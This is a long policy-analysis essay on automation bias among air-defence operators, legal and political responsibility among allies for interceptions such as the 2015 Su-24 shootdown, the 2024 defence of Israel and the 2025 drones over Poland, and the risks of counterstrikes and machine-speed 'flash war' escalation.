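*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for automation bias and algorithm aversion among 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and several European states. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their first answer was the baseline for measuring the effect of the advice. The experiment also varied how competent participants were told the adviser was.

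Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected their answers. This may mean that a brief introduction to AI could make a crew's judgement worse. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI, and those who knew a lot may have differed in other ways.

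Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. Their later study with Samotin gives some reason to doubt that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust was better calibrated. They were less than half as likely as the public to accept a mistaken recommendation and scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge, according to Defense One (2026).

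Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited volunteered for the survey. They typically spent 12 minutes on it, for very little course credit. Kahn and her colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Air defence crews, unlike the cadets, also have to make such judgements after hours of watching a screen.

Other experiments have had conflicting results. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two-thirds of participants in simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though researchers had told them it could be wrong. Its advice was in fact random. In two other experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral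 damage, but explanations of its advice reduced this distrust.

The Israeli result may not carry over to air defence. An officer who doubts a recommended strike can usually hold back at little risk to himself. But if a Patriot crew doubts a missile warning and holds fire, it may die if the warning is right, so firing can seem like the cautious choice.

Short surveys may also miss the effect of long experience with a reliable machine. Kahn and her colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An American general told Hawley's laboratory that a Patriot operator's day was almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic", conditions that a 12-minute survey can't reproduce. The 2003 inquiries are closer to the real conditions, but they cover only two shootdowns by crews with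 the same training. The evidence suggests that good training reduces over-trust, but doesn't show how much would remain in a crew with seconds to act.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an Italian jet under a NATO commander fires at the wrong aircraft over Lithuania because of a false track from a third ally's radar. Lawyers would look first to Italy, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

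Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act shares responsibility only if it knows the circumstances of that act, so an ally that passed on a false track in good faith would probably not be legally responsible. Its position would be much weaker if it had known its radar was faulty and said nothing.

NATO itself could be responsible too. Under the commission's 2011 rules, an international organisation is responsible for what borrowed forces do if it had effective control over the act. In the Italian case, NATO's commander would have ordered the shot, but Italy could have attached caveats and would still be in charge of disciplining the pilot. Courts seldom get to settle such questions. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslavia sued ten member states individually at the International Court of Justice, which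 hears cases only between states. The court found it had no jurisdiction.

The allies have clearer rules about who pays for damage. Under their 1951 agreement on the status of forces, the host country settles civilians' claims for damage caused by visiting forces on duty, then shares the cost with the states that sent them. If one visiting state alone is responsible, it pays 75 per cent and the host pays 25. If the Italian missile caused €1 million of damage, Italy would owe €750,000 and Lithuania €250,000. If Italy and another visiting ally were both responsible and Lithuania was not, each of the two would pay €400,000 and Lithuania €200,000. The agreement also divides the cost when nobody can establish whose forces caused the damage.

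This formula does not apply to war damage in a conflict under Article 5, when mistakes are most likely. The agreements covering American forces in Japan and South Korea contain a similar 75–25 split.

The firing state usually pays compensation, though it may not admit fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655 without accepting legal liability. Political leaders tend to blame the adversary who created the danger. After Przewodów, Stoltenberg said that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because it had attacked Ukraine, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said much the same about the house in Wyryki. Blaming the adversary is reasonable as a moral judgement, but it does not explain why a particular missile went astray.

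Crews are rarely punished, especially if they followed their rules and training. White's father said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible for his son's death. In such cases responsibility shifts to the people who set the computer's criteria, wrote the rules and designed the training, and in an alliance those people may work for another government. The British inquiry into the Tornado relied on the US Army's cooperation to identify failures in all three areas. It could not order the Army to correct them, so it recommended that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

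## Whether one ally's interception commits the others

Allies have promised to help each other against an attack. The fourth premise of the argument about speed is that one ally's interception can commit the others before their governments have decided. The interception might create a legal duty, put those governments under political pressure, or lead the adversary to treat all the allies as enemies.

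### What the treaties require

NATO explains that, under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, allies have a duty to help when a member has suffered an armed attack and requests or accepts collective action. An interception satisfies neither condition. Whether a drone's flight into Poland was an armed attack does not depend on whether a pilot shot the drone down.

Many incursions would not count as armed attacks. In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident" by its scale and effects. A drone that strays over a border and crashes in a field is closer to a frontier incident, while a deliberate strike that killed dozens of people would probably count as an armed attack.

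Even after an armed attack, each ally owes only "such action as it deems necessary". In the late 1940s, European negotiators wanted the United States to promise to send forces automatically, but it refused. Article 11 gives governments further discretion, since members carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes. In some countries, parliament must approve before troops go abroad.

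The duty still requires allies to judge in good faith whether an attack has occurred, and a government that recognised an attack and then did nothing would find its inaction hard to justify. But help need not mean fighting. After the attacks of September 2001, allies agreed on eight measures, including shared intelligence and access to ports and airfields. At the United States' request, seven NATO radar aircraft with crews from 13 countries also helped patrol American skies for about seven months.

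CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression* describes the allies as voting on whether an armed attack has taken place. NATO itself says that the treaty prescribes no procedure and that allies may make the assessment individually or together. On either account, an officer who fires an interceptor cannot make that decision for the allies.

An interception could still lead indirectly to a legal duty for other allies if the adversary retaliated. Article 6 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* extends the Article 5 guarantee to members' forces, ships and aircraft in the Mediterranean. In April 2024 two American destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean shot down Iranian missiles bound for Israel, which is not a NATO member. If Iran had hit one of those ships in reply, the United States could have invoked Article 5, and even allies that had taken no part in defending Israel would have owed it some help. They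 would have had no such duty under the treaty if the ship had been in the Red Sea, which Article 6 does not cover.

This is the best legal argument for the fourth premise. Even so, the duty would come from Iran's attack on the ship, and each ally would choose what to send.

Under the American treaties in Asia, the commitment to act also depends on an attack. In the 1953 treaty with South Korea, each country declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" if an enemy attacked the other's territory in the Pacific area. The 1960 treaty with Japan has nearly the same wording but covers only territory under Japanese administration. Both treaties leave the response to each country's constitutional processes.

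If a Japanese destroyer shot down a North Korean missile aimed at Guam, South Korea would have a duty to act because Guam is American territory in the Pacific, but it would have the same duty if the destroyer had missed. If North Korea then struck Japan in retaliation, the United States would have to respond under its treaty with Japan, but South Korea would not.

### Whose airspace it is

A government needs a different legal justification depending on where it intercepts something.

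| Place of the interception | What the firing state needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over its own territory | Its sovereignty over its airspace | Polish jets over Poland, 2025 |
| Over an ally's territory | The ally's consent | Dutch jets over Poland, 2025 |
| Over a third state | That state's consent, and a justification for defending someone else | An American Patriot in Iraq, 2024 |
| Above the atmosphere | A justification for destroying another state's missile, but nobody's permission to be there | American SM-3 interceptors, 2024 |

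A state can destroy an intruding drone over its own territory without claiming to have suffered an armed attack. It has less freedom against aircraft with people aboard, and international law forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, with a narrow exception for self-defence. An ally that fires with the territorial state's consent can rely on that state's sovereignty, so neither government has to declare that a war has begun.

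A state that intercepts missiles on behalf of a country under attack usually relies on collective self-defence. In March 2026 British jets shot down Iranian drones and missiles aimed at Gulf states. Just Security judged that such interceptions appeared lawful. The University of Birmingham's *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* adds that the helping state must show that the victim asked for help. Britain told the UN on 9 March that at least three Gulf states had asked, according to the University of Birmingham's *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (2026).

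A third state under the missile's path is in the most awkward position. The missile has already violated its airspace, and debris from an interception meant to protect people elsewhere may fall on its towns. If its government agrees to the interception, the attacker may accuse it of taking sides. In April 2024 Jordan, which lies between Iran and Israel, shot down objects in its airspace and described this as protecting its own citizens, a justification that did not require a request from Israel.

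### Entrapment and promises

The law leaves governments a great deal of choice, but they may feel they have much less. In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described a dilemma that allies face. Each ally fears that its partners will fail to help it (abandonment) and that they will draw it into their quarrels (entrapment). Promising firmer support makes an ally more worth keeping, so its partners are less likely to abandon it. But it also makes entrapment more likely, because a partner sure of support can take more risks.

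US Senator Forrest Donnell raised the issue of entrapment in 1948, before NATO existed, and Senator Rand Paul proposed an amendment expressing similar concerns in 2023, according to CEPA's *Willfully Vague*.

Suppose State A has promised to defend State B. A is entrapped if B, relying on A's help, provokes a neighbour into attacking for an aim that A does not share. If the neighbour invades without provocation, A is not entrapped, because it is fighting to keep its promise, however much it regrets the losses. By this standard, a government that lends its jets to NATO to shoot down drones is not entrapped when they shoot one down.

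Chain-ganging is a more specific danger. In 1990 Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (a different Snyder) used the term, which evokes prisoners chained together at the ankle, for states that follow a reckless ally into war because they could not survive its defeat. Their main example was 1914, when Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it could not risk losing its only dependable ally.

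Integrated defence makes each ally's security depend to some extent on protecting the others' equipment, although no country's survival depends on the interception of one drone. The radar at Kürecik gives warning to all of NATO, so in March 2026 every member, including those that opposed the war, had a reason to protect it from Iran. This shared interest had a limited effect, as NATO sent a Patriot battery to guard the radar but the allies did not join the war.

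In 2015 the political scientist Michael Beckley counted only five episodes since 1945 in which alliances had even seemed to pull the United States into a conflict, and argued that its own interests explained most of its actions in them. But the United States is the ally best able to refuse to take part. A small country with an American radar on its soil has less say over how others use that radar, so Beckley's finding gives it little reason to expect that it could stay out of a conflict.

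A common command might add to the pressure. When a jet under NATO command fires, it acts in the name of all 32 members, and a government that objects has to criticise the alliance as well as another country. After the drones entered Poland in September 2025, SACEUR said, "What affects one ally affects us all", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If this pressure is strong, allies are likely to do more after a shot under NATO command than after one under national orders.

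### The Russian bomber in 2015

Türkiye fired under purely national orders on 24 November 2015, when one of its F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. Turkish controllers had noticed two aircraft of unknown nationality and warned them ten times in five minutes to turn south. One left Turkish airspace and the other was hit, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace* (2015). The bomber crashed in Syria, and one of its two crew members died. Russia insisted the bomber had never entered Turkish airspace.

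The shootdown was a clear case of pre-delegation, because Turkish pilots had standing orders to shoot down any military aircraft that violated the country's airspace from Syria. Turkish officials had told the Russian ambassador about these orders after two incursions in early October. The F-16 pilots did not need to know the bomber's nationality, which Türkiye says it learned only from Russia's announcements.

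The allies learned of the shot afterwards. The North Atlantic Council met that evening at Türkiye's request, and Turkish officials shared the radar tracks, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace*. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said assessments from several allies matched the Turkish account. He expressed solidarity with Türkiye and, in the same statement, called for calm and de-escalation. He said NATO itself had not been in direct contact with Russia about the incident. Six days later he said all allies supported Türkiye's right to defend its airspace, and he welcomed its efforts to talk to Moscow.

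An ally would have found it hard to say anything else in public, so the shot did create some political pressure. The practical help was modest. On 18 December the allies agreed to send surveillance aircraft, ships and more air policing, and even the surveillance aircraft annoyed some German lawmakers, according to Defense News' *NATO reconnaissance plane deployment to Turkey irks German lawmakers* (2015).

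*Germany pulls Patriot systems from Turkey* (Bekdil, 2015) reports that Germany also withdrew its Patriot batteries from Türkiye that month. Germany had announced the withdrawal in August, before the shootdown, so it was not a punishment. But if the incident had bound the allies tightly to Türkiye, Germany would have found it hard to leave a month later. Spain kept its battery there.

President Vladimir Putin tried to spread the blame by saying that Russia had given the United States the bomber's flight path beforehand, and that "we were hit exactly there and at that time", according to Agence France-Presse's *US knew flight path of plane downed by Turkey* (2015). But Russia aimed its economic measures at Türkiye, as Middle East Eye's *Putin* reported. It stopped charter flights to Türkiye and banned many Turkish fruits and vegetables, but took no comparable measures against the other allies.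 Relations between Russia and Türkiye began to recover in June 2016, after Türkiye's president expressed regret.

### Drones over Poland

The Dutch jets that fired over Poland on 10 September 2025 were under NATO command. Brekelmans (2025), in *Situatie in Oekraïne*, had told the Dutch parliament in July that F-35s would go to Poland from 1 September to 1 December, at the request of NATO's military headquarters. They would protect a centre that forwards military aid to Ukraine, mainly against drones and cruise missiles. The Netherlands transferred authority over the jets to NATO for that period.

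When the pilots shot down drones in the second week of the deployment, they were doing the job the minister had described two months earlier. The Dutch government itself had made the commitment, and parliament had had time to object.

Italian surveillance planes and NATO refuelling aircraft supported the Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s, Reuters (2025) reported. The jets shot down at least three of the 21 drones that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said had entered the country, according to Liang (2025) in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. SHAPE called it the first time that NATO planes had engaged potential threats in allied airspace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Russian Drones Over Poland*.

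If firing under a common command committed allies to a fight, it would probably have done so when NATO jets shot down Russian drones over Poland. But a source in the alliance soon said NATO was not treating the incursion as an attack, although early signs suggested it was intentional, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland* (2025). TWZ's *After Unprecedented Night Of Downing Drones Over Poland* (2025) reported that NATO announced no immediate change in its forces. Tusk called the incursion the closest Poland had come to open conflict since the Second World War, but saw no reason to think war was near. President Trump said it could have been a mistake.

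The allies' main response came two days later, after the talks Poland requested under Article 4. Rutte and SACEUR announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence from the Baltic to the Black Sea. NATO (2025) said the operation would combine traditional forces with new technology against drones. The first contributions were two fighters and a frigate from Denmark, three fighters from France and four from Germany, according to UNITED24 Media's *Rutte and NATO Commander to Address Russian Drone Breaches in Poland*. The United States announced no additional forces that day, and most other allies could wait to decide what to offer.

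Eastern Sentry was still a real commitment, and the interceptions may have contributed to it. But in a speech quoted in the Polish government's *Eastern Sentry* (2025), Tusk credited Polish diplomacy and consultations with key countries. Events in Estonia nine days after the interceptions also suggest that the shots mattered less than the incursion. Nobody fired at the Russian jets there, but Estonia got formal talks and an extended stay for an Italian air defence battery.

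Russia denied having targeted Poland, and the chief of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming. Neither government threatened the Netherlands for shooting down the drones.

### The defence of Israel

Several states defended Israel together on the night of 13 April 2024 without a common command, and the United States and Israel have no mutual defence treaty. Iran was retaliating for an Israeli strike that killed senior Iranian officers in Damascus on 1 April. It launched more than 100 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 150 drones, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024).

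Israel's Arrow system destroyed most of the ballistic missiles. The two American destroyers destroyed four to six, an American Patriot near Erbil in Iraq hit one more, and American aircraft shot down over 70 drones. British, French and Jordanian forces also took part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US doesn't seek war with Iran, looks to curb Israeli response*.

The ballistic missiles needed only minutes to reach Israel, but the governments had been preparing for about ten days. An American official said that each government has its own legal standards and authorities, and that putting them in place takes diplomatic and military work. Officers then settled who would shoot at what. American and Israeli forces coordinated their shots to avoid interfering with each other, but each remained under its own government.

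American officials said the United States would take no part in an Israeli counterattack. Britain's foreign secretary, David Cameron, confirmed that British jets had shot down a small number of drones and urged Israel to "think with head as well as heart", according to Morningstar's *Cameron urges Israel to be smart and not escalate tensions with Iran*. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told parliament that Israel had a right to defend itself, according to Hansard's *Iran-Israel Update* (2024). Israel carried out a limited strike on Iran on 19 April, and none of the countries that had helped defend it joined in.

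One of the American officials argued that successful missile defence gives leaders "space and flexibility" in deciding how to respond. This reverses the fourth premise. If the missiles had killed hundreds of Israelis, Israel would probably have retaliated much more forcefully, and its partners would have been under more pressure to help. By preventing those deaths, the interceptions made it easier for everyone to avoid further escalation.

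But the same protection can encourage an ally to take risks, because a government that expects others to stop the enemy's reply may be more willing to attack. The United States said it had no part in the Damascus strike, yet its ships and aircraft helped shield Israel from the retaliation. Glenn Snyder described this kind of entrapment, and it can grow with each successful defence.

Later events are consistent with that worry but do not prove it. Israel attacked Iran again in June 2025, and American forces again helped to intercept Iran's retaliation. Nine days into that war, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump had his own reasons to want those sites destroyed, so it would be a stretch to say the interceptions drew him into the war.

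| Case | Authority to fire | What other states did next | How the adversary treated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bomber, 2015 | Turkish standing orders | Expressed solidarity, urged calm, sent aircraft and ships | Punished only Türkiye |
| Defence of Israel, 2024 | Each state's own | Refused to join a counterattack | Did not attack them |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 | NATO command for the Dutch jets | Held Article 4 talks, began Eastern Sentry | Denied targeting Poland |

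After the shots over Poland in 2025, the allies sent more fighters than they had after the Turkish one in 2015, as one would expect if a common command added to the pressure. But Russia was also a much greater threat to Europe in 2025 than in 2015, which could explain the difference by itself.

### What an adversary can see

An opponent that wants to punish an interception has to decide whom to blame. It can often identify the weapon, because governments tend to announce their successes and debris carries markings. The sensor and the commander are harder to identify, because a radar track that passes through a network leaves no public trace and an order may reach a pilot through several countries.

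Even friendly accounts can leave it unclear whether one country or the alliance made an interception. Jets shot down a drone over Romania in July 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time* credits Romania in its headline, but reports that NATO's Air Command said later that day that allied fighters under NATO command had done it. Either version could suit the Russian government, depending on whether it wanted a quarrel with Romania or with NATO.

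Evidence may therefore matter less than what the adversary wants. In 2015 Putin publicly linked the United States to the loss of the bomber, but he gained more by isolating Türkiye than by confronting NATO. In April 2024, while its attack was still under way, Iran told Washington through Swiss diplomats that it would be finished once the attack ended. Iran knew that American forces were shooting down its missiles and chose not to target those forces.

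Britain tried to influence that choice in 2026. In *PM statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer announced on 1 March that British jets had intercepted Iranian strikes, but stressed that Britain had not been involved in the American and Israeli attack. Iran does not seem to have accepted the distinction. An apparently Iranian drone attacked the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026).

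It is impossible to tell whether the interceptions provoked that attack, because in the same statement Starmer had allowed American forces to use British bases against Iranian missile sites, which gave Iran a stronger grievance. Chatham House thought that Britain had a right to a limited and proportionate response to the attack but seemed reluctant to use it, perhaps to avoid a direct conflict. An adversary can therefore treat a country as a party to the fight without forcing it to fight back.

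The law could make such restraint harder to maintain. Hansard's *Middle East* (2026) records a debate on 11 March in which Lord Verdirame, an international lawyer, pointed out that once an armed conflict has begun, the law of armed conflict permits attacks on all military objectives. He was discussing what Britain might target in Iran, but the rule applies to both sides. If shooting down drones had made Britain a party to the conflict, Iran could argue that British airfields had become military targets, whatever ministers had said about defence. Lawyers disagree on whether destroying uncrewed weapons is enough to start an armed conflict between two states.

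### Few cases and cautious governments

None of the three cases led other allies into a war within weeks, but three cases can't establish much. If each had the same independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance of seeing no such war in *n* cases would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With three cases, this probability stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 63 per cent. Adding the four missiles near Türkiye in March 2026, the four Baltic shootdowns and the Romanian one makes 12 cases and lowers that figure to about 22 per cent. Even 22 per cent is too low, because the cases are not independent. The same few governments were involved in most of them, and each government learned from the earlier cases.

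All the targets except the Su-24 were also uncrewed. Russia reacted far more harshly to the death of one Su-24 airman than to the loss of any drone. No jet under NATO command has shot down a crewed Russian aircraft in modern times.

Both sides also had reasons for restraint. Russia was fighting in Syria in 2015 and in Ukraine in 2025, and had reason to avoid another conflict. Türkiye depended on Russian gas. Iran wanted to answer Israel in 2024 without starting a war with the United States. But a state already planning to attack NATO might use an interception as a pretext.

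Governments also avoid the interceptions that seem most likely to commit them. After the defence of Israel, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked why allies would not protect Ukrainian skies in the same way. The law was not the main obstacle, since Ukraine could have consented. Cameron replied that NATO troops should not directly engage Russian ones, to avoid a wider European war. Britain had just shot down Iranian drones, but his answer shows that it took the risk of being drawn in seriously when the opponent was Russia. The record of allied interceptions is calm partly because governments have avoided the riskiest ones.

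### The fear of being left alone

Ukraine's complaint points to the risk of abandonment, the other half of Snyder's dilemma. If a treaty lets each ally decide what action is necessary, an ally can decide that very little is needed. A country on NATO's eastern border may fear this more than an ally that shoots too soon.

Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki (2025), of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argued a week after the incursion into Poland that a weak response would embolden Russia. They thought Trump's lack of interest in European security increased this risk. *Flight test* (Schultz 2025) likewise reported that the United States was raising doubts among its European allies.

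Fast interception eases part of this fear. If 32 governments had to approve every shot, an adversary could count on at least one hesitating. When jets fire under rules governments have already accepted, the threatened country gets help without having to ask for it at the time. An officer from another country who fires in its defence also gives it some evidence that the alliance works.

But that evidence concerns drones and missiles, and the greater fear is of a war. The Netherlands could shoot down drones over Poland at little risk to its own citizens. Pre-delegated authority to fire at drones does not settle whether it would send thousands of soldiers to hold Polish territory. An ally could even offer air defence as a low-risk substitute for a firmer promise.

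Governments can also make promises that depend on what the adversary does rather than on which ally fires. In September 2026 NATO leaders pledged that the alliance would increase support for Ukraine if strikes landed close to its territory. Less than a day later, Italian jets destroyed a drone over Lithuania, according to Associated Press' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026). The pledge gives Russia a reason to keep its weapons away from the border. It also lets allies respond without fighting Russia, though a stray Ukrainian drone would give them no reason to carry out the pledge.

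## Where interception turns into attack

Britain announced two steps on 1 March 2026, both meant to protect people from Iranian missiles. British jets had destroyed weapons already in the air, but American forces could now use British bases to bomb launchers on Iranian soil and kill the soldiers who operated them.

A strike on a launcher carries more risk of commitment than an interception does. The attacking state uses force on another country's territory, so it must justify the strike as self-defence rather than as policing its own airspace. An ally that lends a base for the strike has helped to attack, and will find it harder to stay out of any fighting that follows. The adversary, with deaths to avenge and fewer weapons left, may decide to use the rest.

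Striking back also requires far more knowledge than intercepting, as the Przewodów case showed. A strike before launch requires judging what the launcher's crew is about to do. Bombing a launcher because of a false warning may start a war, whereas firing at a false track over empty sea wastes an interceptor.

In 2014 the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy, ran a war game in which people played the United States, Japan and China in a future amphibious war. In the game, an American strike on the Chinese mainland crossed a red line for China. Striking a launcher is even more dangerous if it may hold a nuclear weapon. A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. Outsiders do not know whether any machine could carry out such a strike automatically.

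### One track, two uses

A computer that predicts where a ballistic missile will land can also run the calculation backwards to find where it came from. An error of 10 metres a second in the missile's measured velocity, projected back over 60 seconds, misplaces the launch point by about 600 metres. Infrared satellites can detect the exhaust at the launch site. The warning link between the United States, Japan and South Korea already carries the locations of launch sites, so only the three governments' rules stop them from using the link to plan strikes.

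A launch point soon goes out of date, however. After ten minutes, a mobile launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. A cruise missile flying 1,000 km at 880 km/h takes 68 minutes to arrive, and by then the circle covers about 6,500 square kilometres. To hit the launcher, an attacker needs either a faster missile or sensors that keep tracking the launcher as it moves.

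*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in a security journal, describes how AI could combine data from drones and other sensors to track mobile launchers almost continuously. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons this way might feel pressure to fire first. It might also build more launchers, as Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) suggested North Korea could do. Interceptor crews have little need to follow a launcher once it has fired, so an adversary could reasonably see such tracking as preparation for a strike.

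### NATO's offensive operations

NATO's 2025 air and missile defence policy sets out four aims: no threat, no launch, no impact and no consequences. Interceptors serve the third aim, no impact. To prevent launches, NATO relies on deterrence and on offensive operations that destroy missiles and aircraft before an adversary can use them. It calls such operations "an integral part" of air and missile defence, but describes its ballistic missile defence as "purely defensive".

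Both descriptions can be accurate. Ballistic missile defence consists of particular sensors, command posts and interceptors, and these can be incapable of attack even if the alliance also owns bombers. But the policy also calls for integrating defensive and offensive capabilities, and an adversary has to plan for what they could do together.

Russia has long made a version of this objection about the American interceptor sites in Romania and Poland, whose launchers resemble those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States replies that the sites lack the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. In August 2019, weeks after leaving the treaty that banned such weapons on land, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a similar launcher on a Californian island. The test makes the American assurance harder for Moscow to accept, though it doesn't show that the European sites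 can fire Tomahawks.

The policy assigns NATO the authority to defend allies but does not specify who would approve a strike. The public accounts of the wider Baltic mandate of July 2026 all concern objects in allied airspace. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the main change was the authority granted to SACEUR, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Nothing published suggests that this authority covers strikes on launchers in Russia or Belarus. A NATO strike there would presumably need the North Atlantic Council's consent, though any member could act under its own orders.

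The Council has authorised strikes in advance before. On 30 January 1999 it allowed NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, to order air strikes on Yugoslavia. He gave the order on 23 March, after further consultations, and the bombing began the next day. A standing permission for an officer to hit any launcher that fired at an ally would go much further, because the 1999 authority covered one named country, was held by a civilian, and left governments more than seven weeks to change their minds.

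### Japan's counterstrike capability

Japan's government has held since 1956 that the constitution permits strikes on enemy missile bases when no other means of self-defence exists, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). For decades it chose not to acquire weapons for such strikes, but in December 2022 it decided to do so, and it has since bought American Tomahawks.

Japan's new National Security Strategy allows a counterstrike when an armed attack on the country has included ballistic missiles or similar weapons. The strike must be the minimum necessary, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Significance and Challenges of Possessing the Counterstrike Capability*. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, reports that a companion document rules out striking first "at a stage when no armed attack has occurred".

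That rule depends on when an attack begins, and Japanese governments say it begins before a missile lands. In 2003 Shigeru Ishiba, then head of the Defence Agency, told parliament that an attack could have begun if North Korea declared that it would turn Tokyo into a sea of fire and then started fuelling a missile. Many newer North Korean missiles use solid fuel and need no fuelling before launch, so a future Cabinet might not have that warning sign.

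In Japan, a counterstrike needs far more political approval than an interception. It goes through the same Cabinet and Diet procedure as defending an ally, and the National Security Council deliberates on the plan first, according to the Ministry of Defense. The advance orders that let crews shoot down North Korean missiles cover only objects in flight, so they don't authorise a strike on a launcher. Once a defence operation has begun, ministers might delegate the choice of particular targets, but the published rules do not settle this.

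Japan would lose little by keeping the decision to launch a Tomahawk with a minister in Tokyo. The missile may take an hour to arrive, so taking ten minutes to reach the minister matters much less than it would for an interceptor crew.

### South Korea's plan to strike before launch

South Korea's defence plans combine missile defence with Kill Chain, a plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. The Carnegie Endowment also lists a third part, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, which threatens North Korea's leaders. South Korean officials originally described Kill Chain as a 30-minute sequence, with one minute to detect a threat, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike.

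Officers deciding on a strike on a launcher would have three minutes, about as long as an interceptor crew might have, but their decision is much harder because they would have to judge from the launcher's movements that its crew was about to attack rather than train or bluff. The government has not published who must approve the strike. The president would seem the natural person to decide, as commander of the armed forces, but the government has also not published whether anyone may act if the president cannot be reached.

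For artillery, South Korea has openly delegated authority to strike back. On 23 November 2010, North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. The marines on the island returned fire within about 15 minutes, but their radar had failed to locate the North Korean guns, so they first fired at targets chosen beforehand. The next defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told frontline units to respond first and report afterwards.

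The decision on wider retaliation took longer and involved an ally. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, recalled in his memoir that Washington found Seoul's first plans disproportionate. American leaders spent days on the telephone urging restraint. Because local commanders had already answered the shelling, both governments had time to argue about using aircraft. Kill Chain would remove that time, because it is meant to strike before the first missile is launched.

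The prospect of such strikes also affects what each side builds. The Carnegie Endowment found that the two Koreas' reactions to each other had sped up the spread of missiles in the region.

### The flash-war argument

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered within the hour. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, used this "flash crash" to warn of a "flash war", as Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, recounts. The argument needs four premises:

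1. Both sides let machines fire without a person's approval.
2. Each side's machines treat the other's actions as a reason to fire.
3. The replies do not get weaker as the exchange continues.
4. All this happens before leaders can stop it.

Whether an incident grows depends on the third premise. Suppose each automated shot provokes *r* further shots on average. If *r* is 0.5, one shot leads to an average total of two, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), and the exchange dies out. If *r* is 1.5, the tenth round of replies alone contains about 58 shots on average.

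Systems that only intercept can satisfy the first premise, as a ship's gun does in automatic mode, and they easily satisfy the fourth, but they normally fail the second and third. An interceptor flies at a missile and never approaches the attacker's ships or bases, so it doesn't give the attacker's automatic defences a target. If two sides had automated only their interceptors, the automatic firing would stop once there were no targets left.

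A ship in automatic mode might destroy a surveillance drone whose owner has programmed its forces to answer such a loss with an anti-ship missile. The exchange would then escalate because the drone's owner had automated an attack. Some interceptors can also be used to attack. The American SM-6 can hit ships, and Russia has fired S-300 air defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. A nearby warship's computer could not determine from the launch alone whether the crew intended to intercept or attack.

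Speed could also lead governments to loosen their control of other weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a government that feared losing a fast conventional war might delegate authority over nuclear weapons in advance. The article also gives reasons to doubt this, since leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis and armed forces want weapons that work reliably. That argument is persuasive for a state confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, but North Korea has less reason for such confidence.

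### RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a war game set in a future east Asia dominated by China. The game included the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea, whose armed forces had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the question behind the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if people make decisions at that speed.

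In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, Japan and the United States held an early exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched, but later sent one destroyer, on its AI's advice, to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When that failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, in which Japan lost an uncrewed cargo ship. China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

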